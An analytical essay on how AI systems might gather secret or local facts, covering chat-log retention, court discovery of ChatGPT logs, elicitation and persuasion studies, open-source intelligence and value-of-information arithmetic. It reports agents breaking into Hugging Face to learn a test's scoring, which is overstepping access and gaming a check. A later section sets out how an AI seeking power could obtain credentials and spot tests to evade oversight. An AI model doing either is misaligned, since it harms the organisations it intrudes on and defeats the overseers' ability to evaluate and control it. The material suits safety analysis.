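Suppose three employees of a company use the same assistant one afternoon. One asks how merger contracts handle a canceled deal, another looks for hotel rooms in Rotterdam for eight lawyers, and the third drafts a note postponing the quarterly results. Each request is ordinary, but together they suggest that the company is about to merge with another and that the talks are in Rotterdam. No copy of the model has all three requests, but the provider's servers store them all, at least for a while.

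Several features can connect separate sessions. *Memory* saves notes from a user's conversations and supplies them to the assistant in later ones. It usually connects only one person's sessions. OpenAI lets users open a temporary chat that adds nothing to memory but can still draw on existing memories if the user wants a personalized answer.

If an assistant can search a company's shared documents, any employee can ask it about a colleague's file that they have permission to open. Many companies have files that are open to more people than their owners realize. An assistant doesn't change the permissions, but it makes these files much easier to find.

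Training can also combine conversations, though not very precisely. It adjusts a new model's parameters using many people's text, and the model may not recall a fact that appeared only once. Sometimes it can, though. In 2020 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got the language model GPT-2 to reproduce names and phone numbers from its training data. Training is also too slow for secrets that expire quickly, because a surprise merger or attack planned for next week will be public by the time a company releases a model trained on this month's conversations.

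Stored logs are the most complete source because they keep the exact words and can cover every user. The provider decides who may search them and with what tools. Anthropic's Clio system, for instance, uses AI models to summarize patterns across users' conversations without showing staff the original text. A provider could use similar technology to look for particular facts. An AI system with that access could find facts in many users' conversations that a copy of the same model helping one user would not see.

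### How long providers keep conversations

Deleting a chat removes it from the user's history right away, but providers can keep copies longer. The table lists the consumer terms in OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's notice.

| Provider | Ordinary chats | Longer exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Legal or security needs, or chats already separated from the account |
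| Anthropic | As long as "reasonably necessary", or up to 30 days after the user deletes them | Up to 5 years without identifying details if the user allows training, and up to 2 years for suspected violations of its rules |
| Google | 18 months by default, though users can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Up to 3 years for chats that human reviewers have seen, even if the user deletes them |

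Users can choose shorter periods. Google keeps temporary chats for 72 hours, while OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety. But deleting a conversation can't remove it from a model already trained on it, as Anthropic acknowledges.

Companies usually get stricter data protections than individuals. OpenAI may train its models on an individual's ChatGPT conversations unless the person opts out, but it does not train on business customers' data by default. According to OpenAI's terms for developers, it keeps monitoring logs of what they send to its models for up to 30 days, with exceptions. An employee who uses a personal account for work may therefore put the employer's secrets under the weaker consumer protections.

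People may see the conversations too. Google tells users not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users sued OpenAI in September 2026, alleging that outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that in another privacy case, OpenAI argued that its terms expressly tell users it may disclose their prompts to third parties.

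### Stored conversations in court

A court can also override a provider's promise to delete conversations. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for using their articles to train its models, and they want ChatGPT's logs as evidence. In May 2025 a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. OpenAI therefore had to keep many conversations that users believed they had erased. The general duty to preserve new chats ended that September.

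The publishers first asked for 120 million of the tens of billions of logs that OpenAI had preserved. OpenAI offered 20 million, then proposed to search those and hand over only the conversations involving the publishers' work. According to Lee's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026), Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected this proposal because unrelated conversations could also show whether ChatGPT competes with newspapers. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reports that District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order in January 2026.

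Stein accepted that users have a sincere interest in privacy, but he thought the small sample, the removal of identifying details and the court's limits on who could use the logs protected users well enough. He also distinguished the logs from wiretapped phone calls because users had sent their messages to OpenAI voluntarily. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, the sample runs from December 2022 to November 2024 and leaves out deleted chats, temporary chats and Enterprise customers' chats.

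Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that Wang ordered OpenAI in March 2026 to produce another 88 million logs. Removing names from the logs only partly protects users, since language models can often identify people from details in their public posts. The court's restrictions on the logs may protect users more than removing their names does.

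It is not clear how easily anyone can find a particular fact in these archives. In July 2026 the publishers asked for sanctions against OpenAI. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) quotes a lawyer for the publishers, who accused the company of misrepresenting for two years its ability to search its logs and training data. *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied this. Searching for copied articles is also easier than searching for secrets, because the publishers know the exact words to look for.

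### Chatbots built to ask

An assistant could ask people for facts instead of waiting for them to volunteer them. Getting a person to reveal a fact in conversation is called *elicitation*. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) tested how well chatbots can do this in an experiment with 502 people, reported in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*.

The researchers built 12 chatbots by combining three language models with four sets of instructions:

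- The ordinary chatbot had no instructions to collect information.
- The direct chatbot openly asked for personal information in every reply.
- The helpful chatbot answered the user's question, then asked for personal information.
- The sympathetic chatbot also offered emotional support, told short stories about other people and assured users that it would keep what they said confidential.

Each participant talked to one chatbot, chosen at random, about any topic they liked. They thought the study was about their experience with it, and the researchers told them the real purpose afterward. A program then counted the pieces of personal information in each conversation.

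More than 90% of the people who talked to a malicious chatbot disclosed some information, compared with 24% of those asked for it on a form in return for a more personal service. More than 80% responded to every request from the chatbot, compared with 6% for the form. Of the three kinds of malicious chatbot, the direct and helpful ones collected the most, in about equal amounts. The sympathetic ones collected less, but still far more than the ordinary chatbots, and participants considered them less of a privacy risk than the other two.

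People also gave more false answers to the direct and helpful chatbots than to the sympathetic one. The researchers checked some answers against the age, country and other details that participants had already given the recruiting company, and in a sample they confirmed 40 cases of false information. Of these, 33 came from people who had talked to a direct or helpful chatbot and four from people who had talked to a sympathetic one. So anyone who needs one true answer may do better with sympathy than with direct questions, even though direct questions produce more answers.

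False answers greatly reduce what an asker can learn. If a quarter of the answers to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question are false and the asker can't tell which, each answer provides about 0.19 bits of information instead of 1 bit. Five independent answers to the same question would together provide less than 1 bit.

The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot's instructions affect how much ordinary people tell it. But participants most often disclosed their age, hobbies and country, which few people guard carefully, and less often disclosed health conditions and income. The chatbots used small or medium-sized open models from 2023 and 2024. Larger models seemed to collect more information, so current models might collect more too, but the experiment can't show whether they could get it from people who seriously resist.

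### Winning agreement is different from learning a secret

The evidence that AI can persuade people is much stronger. Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change with that of a control group who had chatted about something nonpolitical.

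The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They helped choose the topics, could prepare for three weeks and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
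| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, debaters practiced against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their earlier conversations. The coaching did not significantly improve their results. They matched the AI only when the researchers made it write short messages at human speed.

The AI probably won by providing more information. Without limits, it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when it had to write like a human. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

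In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, while talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. The canvassers came from a company that had raised money for the same charity for years.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy discussions, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, the conversations about charity also had no detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

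When someone is after a secret, it matters less whether their persuasion fades. A voter may change her mind again before the election, but an engineer can't take back a password she has revealed, so an AI might need her trust for only ten minutes.

In other respects, the experiments are weak evidence about secrets. People risked nothing by changing an opinion in a survey, and donors risked at most £1 that they had just earned. Someone who reveals a military plan or a company's bid may lose their job or go to prison, and has usually been trained in how to refuse. The AI's apparent advantage was that it could make many claims quickly, which might not help much when the other person has the information.

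A person can give away access without telling anyone a secret. In 2024 Fred Heiding and colleagues sent test emails to 101 volunteers, and 54% clicked the link in messages that an AI had researched and written. The same share clicked in emails by human experts, and 12% did in generic ones. Clicking a link in a test email is a much smaller mistake than handing over a password or a document.

A better test would give people a secret and a good reason to keep it. Researchers could give each participant a short code and pay them £100 if nobody obtained it within a week, while AI systems and human interrogators tried to get it. This would directly measure how well they extract secrets, though participants would have less to lose than a spy or an official. Until someone runs such an experiment, the claim that AI could talk well-guarded secrets out of people has much weaker support than the claim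 that it can change opinions.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

AI systems can also seek access to facts without asking anyone. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, judged in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents' main purpose was to learn how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

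How the program scored the test was a contingent fact. The agents tried to work it out and guessed that the program would check whether they had obtained their answers in the intended way. METR believes the program had no such check, but the agents could have learned this only from evidence about the program itself.

METR based its judgment on the agents' messages and on transcripts of their reasoning. There were too many for its staff to read, so it relied heavily on AI tools that it describes as often unreliable. Its account of the motive is therefore plausible but not certain. Either way, the case shows that AI agents may try to get access to a fact they are missing, even without permission.

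### What stays out of reach

Permissions are the simplest limit on what an assistant can learn. An assistant that can read one person's calendar can't see a colleague's unless somebody shares it, and a company can keep its most sensitive files out of connected folders. Permissions fail if an administrator sets them too broadly or an attacker gets around them. Google warns that connecting an outside company's app could expose a user's data, passwords and accounts to unauthorized access.

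Separate networks provide stronger protection. A copy of a model on a classified network can read the files there, but it has no ordinary way to send them to copies elsewhere. The information would get out only if someone carried it out or the separation failed. The copy inside could still use the files to advise the people who work there, so separation mainly limits what outside copies can learn.

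Facts that nobody has written down are harder still to obtain. When Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the additional logs, she also told it to hand over parts of its president's journal. If he had not written those thoughts down, there would have been no journal to demand, though lawyers could still have questioned him. Two ministers who agree on a plan during a walk, without their phones, leave nothing for an assistant to read. An assistant can learn of the plan when one of them asks it to draft the order, or types a question that only someone with such a plan would ask.

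People can also give an assistant false information on purpose. A company that suspects a leak could put slightly different versions of a fake plan in several folders and wait to see which version a competitor acts on. An assistant that reads only one of these folders may have no way to tell that the plan is fake. To find out, it would need a second source that the company doesn't control.

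## How much strategic knowledge depends on such facts

Secrets may not matter much if a strategist can learn nearly everything else from public material. People who think so often say that 80 to 90% or more of intelligence comes from *open sources*, meaning newspapers, broadcasts, published records and anything else outsiders can lawfully read, watch or buy.

### Where the percentage comes from

The claim goes back at least to April 1947, when Allen Dulles, later the head of the CIA, told a Senate committee that open methods could supply over 80% of the information needed to guide national policy. The figure was his own estimate and included what diplomats and military attachés learned abroad.

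The *Statement by Director of Central Intelligence Hillenkoetter*, prepared for a government commission in about September 1948, gives a more detailed breakdown. Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the CIA's director, attributed 75% of intelligence to "strictly open methods", in which he included attachés' reports and the questioning of travelers, students and employees of American companies. He attributed another 10% to clandestine or semi-clandestine work. A further 10%, he said, could not be collected by any method, and the remaining 5% existed only in the minds of foreign leaders.

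These four figures add up to 100, so Hillenkoetter seems to have been dividing up everything the United States wanted to know. If he had counted only what it obtained, the open share would have been 75/85, or 88%, with no change in the amount known.

Later versions of the claim are no more precise. Friedman (2005) quotes Samuel Wilson, a former director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, who said that 90% of intelligence comes from open sources and called the clandestine tenth merely "more dramatic". *Reexamining the Distinction Between Open Information and Secrets* (Mercado 2005) cites surveys with results from 35% to 95%. Such a wide range suggests that the surveys counted different things.

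It is also hard to decide what counts as secret. Mercado describes Chinese agents who sold a CIA office "inside" reports that were embellished articles from provincial newspapers. During the Second World War, an American intelligence officer surprised an admiral by mentioning the B-29 bomber, which the officer had heard about on Japanese radio even though its use was supposedly classified.

Even an accurate count of items would not measure their importance. Suppose a file on a planned invasion contains 999 public facts about roads, tides and regiments, and one stolen fact, the date. Public facts make up 99.9% of the file, but a defender deciding when to call up the reserves mainly needs the date. Hillenkoetter himself thought clandestine information was often far better than the rest. Mercado, who wants agencies to spend more on open sources, concedes that such sources may not reveal where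 the next bomb will explode.

Timing matters too. Friedman retells a story from L. Craig Johnstone, a former US ambassador to Algeria. Washington urgently wanted to know whether the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat would attend a summit in Algiers, and Johnstone learned the answer from CNN, which showed Arafat arriving. The broadcast was quick and cheap, but anyone who needed the answer a day earlier would have had to ask someone close to Arafat.

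### Why people overrate secrets

People can also give information too much weight because it is secret. *The Secrecy Heuristic*, by Mark Travers and colleagues, reports three experiments on this. In the first, people relied more on secret than on public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates.

Schneier's *Secret Information Is More Trusted* quotes the researchers' description of another experiment. Participants read two real government papers from 1995 that disagreed about whether the United States should stop a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries. The researchers chose at random which paper to describe as previously classified. Most participants thought the paper with that label was more accurate and better reasoned. Because the label was assigned at random, this result is good evidence that the label itself affected their judgment.

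The experiments were about people in general, but professional analysts may have an extra reason to favor secrets. In the Business Standard's *There's so much data even spies are struggling to find secrets*, Senator Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that intelligence officers build their careers on obtaining information covertly.

### Hayek and local knowledge

A lot of useful knowledge is neither published nor deliberately hidden. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that a central planner could calculate the best use of a country's resources only if one mind had all the relevant facts, which never happens. Besides scientific knowledge, an economy depends on knowledge of particular times and places. One person knows that a machine is idle, while another knows that a ship is about to sail half empty. Such facts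 change constantly, and national statistics leave them out by combining things that differ in location or quality.

Prices can convey some of this knowledge. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers use less tin, even if they don't know why it has become scarce. Armen Alchian similarly identified the hydrogen bomb's fuel from share prices. But the price of tin doesn't reveal which mine has closed, and a saboteur might need to know that.

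Hayek was writing about economic planning, in which people usually benefit from acting openly on what they know, but in a conflict they have reasons to hide it. However, shipping databases, phone records and office files now contain many local facts that no central office could have collected in 1945, and software can read them one by one without turning them into statistics.

Hayek's solution was to leave decisions to the person on the spot. A single AI working from summaries at headquarters would lack local knowledge, as his central planner would. Thousands of copies working in different offices would have much more of it, but they would need a way to share what they learned to use it in a common plan.

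### The value of information

According to the intelligence scholar Jennifer Sims, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, the measure of success for intelligence is the competitive edge it provides. Decision theory has a way to calculate such an edge. The *value of information* is how much better a decision turns out, on average, if the person making it knows a fact beforehand:

$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_a U(a,F)\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}\left[U(a,F)\right]$$

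F is the unknown fact, a is an action and U is the value of the result. In the first term, the decision-maker learns F and then picks the best action, while in the second they must pick one action without knowing F. If the same action is best whatever F is, V is zero, however secret F is.

Suppose an attacker wants to destroy a command post that is equally likely to be at any of eight sites. Destroying it is worth 100 and each try uses resources worth 5, so an attacker who knows the site gains 95 on net.

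If a post is hidden at one of eight equally likely sites, and an attacker gains 100 by finding it and loses 5 with each try, an attacker who knows the site gains 95. One who doesn't know the site but can keep trying needs 4.5 tries on average, for an average gain of 100 − 22.5 = 77.5, so knowing the site adds 17.5. If only one try is possible, a guess succeeds one time in eight, for an average gain of 12.5 − 5 = 7.5. Knowing the site then adds 87.5, five times as much, although the attacker lacks 3 bits of information in both cases.

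Partial information also has different effects:

| Sites still possible | Average gain with repeated tries | Average gain with one try |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 77.5 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 87.5 | 20 |
| 2 | 92.5 | 45 |
| 1 | 95 | 95 |

With repeated tries, narrowing the list to two sites provides 15 of the 17.5 points that full knowledge would add. With one try, it provides only 37.5 of the 87.5, because the last bit of information, which singles out the right site, adds the other 50. Public fragments often narrow the possibilities without settling on one, which may be enough for an attacker who can try again but not for one who has a single chance.

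The secret is worth less if the attacker has another way to reach the goal. If the attacker could gain 80 by cutting the only road to all eight sites, knowing the right site would add just 15, whether the attacker had one try or many. The defender can make the secret more valuable by moving the post. If the post moves to one of the eight sites at random after every failed try, the attacker needs eight tries on average instead of 4.5, and knowing the site adds 35 instead of 17.5.

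A secret therefore protects its holder most when the attacker cannot try again and has no other route.

### What a bid for power would require

An AI trying to gain power over people who resist would need several kinds of facts, and some are much easier to get than others.

| Kind of fact | Barrier | Cheapest way to get it |
|---|---|---|
| General science | Computation if the data exist, missing data if nobody has done the experiment | Read the literature and run the missing experiments |
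| Technical know-how | Details that experts haven't written down | Hire or question someone who has done the work |
| Present state of the world | Missing observations, which also go out of date | Buy satellite images and commercial data, read public posts |
| People's intentions | No answer before they decide, missing data afterward | Read their messages or ask them |
| Credentials, such as passwords and keys | Missing data if the choice was random | Persuade someone to grant access, or find a way around the login |
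| The AI's own situation | Missing data if tests look exactly like real use | Look for inconsistencies and wait for more evidence |

Scientific ignorance usually provides only temporary protection, because a failed experiment can be repeated and the answer doesn't change in the meantime. Know-how can take longer to acquire than the written science suggests. In 1974 the sociologist Harry Collins published a study of laboratories trying to copy a new type of laser. None succeeded from written sources alone, and the successful ones had been in contact with people who had already built one. An AI might work out some of the missing details itself, but it would still have to test them on real equipment.

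The present state of the world is increasingly easy to observe. The Business Standard reports that journalists and think tank analysts used commercial satellite images to confirm a Russian troop buildup before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. According to an anonymous source, Houthi rebels in Yemen used Google searches and commercial shipping data to find ships to attack. The head of the CIA's open-source division said its greatest weakness was the scale of what it collects, a problem a capable AI could help solve.

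The same buildup shows why intentions are harder to discover. Governments that accepted the pictures still disagreed about whether Russia would invade. An AI could try to avoid this problem with a plan that works whatever its opponents intend. If no such plan exists, the AI has to influence their decision or learn of it in time to respond.

The defender often determines how many times an attacker can try to guess a credential. A bank that locks an account after three wrong guesses makes even a fairly weak password hard to guess. But someone who steals the bank's file of scrambled passwords can test guesses against it without limit. A flaw in the login software may also let an attacker in without the password. Unlike a random password, a flaw follows from the program's code, so anyone who has the code could find it by reasoning. Finding such flaws is probably the most important way greater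 intelligence could get around a well-chosen secret.

An AI planning to disobey would also need to know whether it was in a test and who was watching. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) asked language models to tell evaluations from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Models have improved since then, but tests can improve too. If a developer copied a real situation exactly, no AI could tell the difference, however intelligent. An AI that mistook a test for real use and misbehaved might never get a real opportunity.

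### The case that missing data limits intelligence

The writer Kevin Kelly calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems *thinkism*. In The Technium's *Thinkism*, he imagines that people recognize the first smarter-than-human AI on February 12, 2045, and predicts that not much will happen the next day. In his view, nobody could discover how cells age just by reading all the existing research and thinking about it, because the answer requires more experiments, and living cells take time to respond. The Technium's *The Thinkism Fallacy* adds that persistence often matters more than brilliance, but this is a weaker objection to AI, since a program doesn't get tired.

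Kelly doubted that an AI could work out within hours how proteins fold. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could. It had learned from roughly 170,000 known structures, which researchers had collected over half a century. Kelly was right that the data had to come first, but the data contained far more information than people had managed to extract.

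Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a more moderate argument in his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024). *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator based on it, lists his five limits on what more intelligence can achieve:

- Experiments take time.
- Some problems need new data.
- Some systems are inherently complex.
- People may resist, or may have to stay involved.
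- The laws of physics rule some things out.

Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits eventually, so they are reasons to expect delays. They offer little reassurance about secrets stored on a network. The definition of powerful AI that he repeats in *The Adolescence of Technology* includes internet access, and he warns there that such an AI could break into computers and read people's communications on a huge scale.

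The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more skeptical. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both predictions still hold, though the first looks less secure than it did in 2025. The best AI systems have so far matched top human forecasters but not beaten them. AI has out-persuaded experts in policy discussions and in soliciting small donations, but neither required people to act against their own interests.

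### Plans that avoid the secret

*If anyone builds it, everyone dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) argues that a superintelligence would defeat humanity even though nobody can predict how, just as a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess engine without foreseeing its moves. Chess is a poor test of this argument when secrets matter, because both players can see the whole board.

Poker is a better test. In January 2017 Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four top professionals over 120,000 hands without seeing their hidden cards. It did this by playing strategies that worked well on average whatever the cards were. This supports the claim that an excellent planner can often do without the secret. But good and bad luck largely canceled out over that many hands, whereas in a single hand a beginner with better cards could have beaten Libratus.

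A lot depends on whether a bid for power is more like a single attempt or many. An AI could repeat many of the early steps, such as earning money, finding software flaws and winning people's trust. An open attack would be harder to repeat, because a failure would alert everyone. A patient AI could use the repeatable steps to gather the facts it needs for the attack, but each step could expose the plan. If each has a 2% chance of doing so, 50 independent steps have about a 64% chance.

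Yudkowsky also thinks a superintelligence would need much less data than people do. He wrote in 2008 that one watching a falling apple through a webcam might consider general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. Even if that is true, it applies only to laws that affect every falling object. The apple would fall the same way whatever a general's password was, so no number of frames would reveal the password.

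Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) responds to the objection that AI would need millions of examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that a data shortage would slow but not stop an *intelligence explosion*, a rapid acceleration in AI progress. This argument concerns skills, which many workers could demonstrate, whereas a rival's plan may be known to only a few people who have good reason to keep it secret.

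Others reply that people will give AI systems the access they need. Companies already connect assistants to their files, and an AI that behaved well would probably get more access over time. Holden Karnofsky argued in 2022 that AIs could be dangerous without being smarter than people. He estimated that the computers used to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for a year. That many copies could collect an enormous number of local facts by ordinary means if people gave them access.

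The missing-data argument is therefore convincing for an isolated AI that has to succeed immediately, but much weaker for one that works inside many organizations for years and can choose when to act.

### New secrets are cheap to make

Defenders can often replace a secret easily, an advantage that doesn't depend on being smarter than the attacker. Anyone can make a new 128-bit key by tossing a coin 128 times. An attacker may spend months obtaining a key that its owner can replace in less than a second. Passwords, meeting places and patrol schedules are also easy to change. A defender who replaces them regularly doesn't have to notice that the old ones have leaked.

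Keeping the new secret is harder, because other people usually need to know it. If 20 people know a plan and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 18%.

Some facts are also hard to change. A government can't easily move its dams, and the Soviet Union could not quickly replace the radars that Adolf Tolkachev had described to the CIA. Changing a secret doesn't help if the attacker can read the new one too. If an AI assistant has access to the mailbox where a new code arrives, the people using the code have to agree on it somewhere else.
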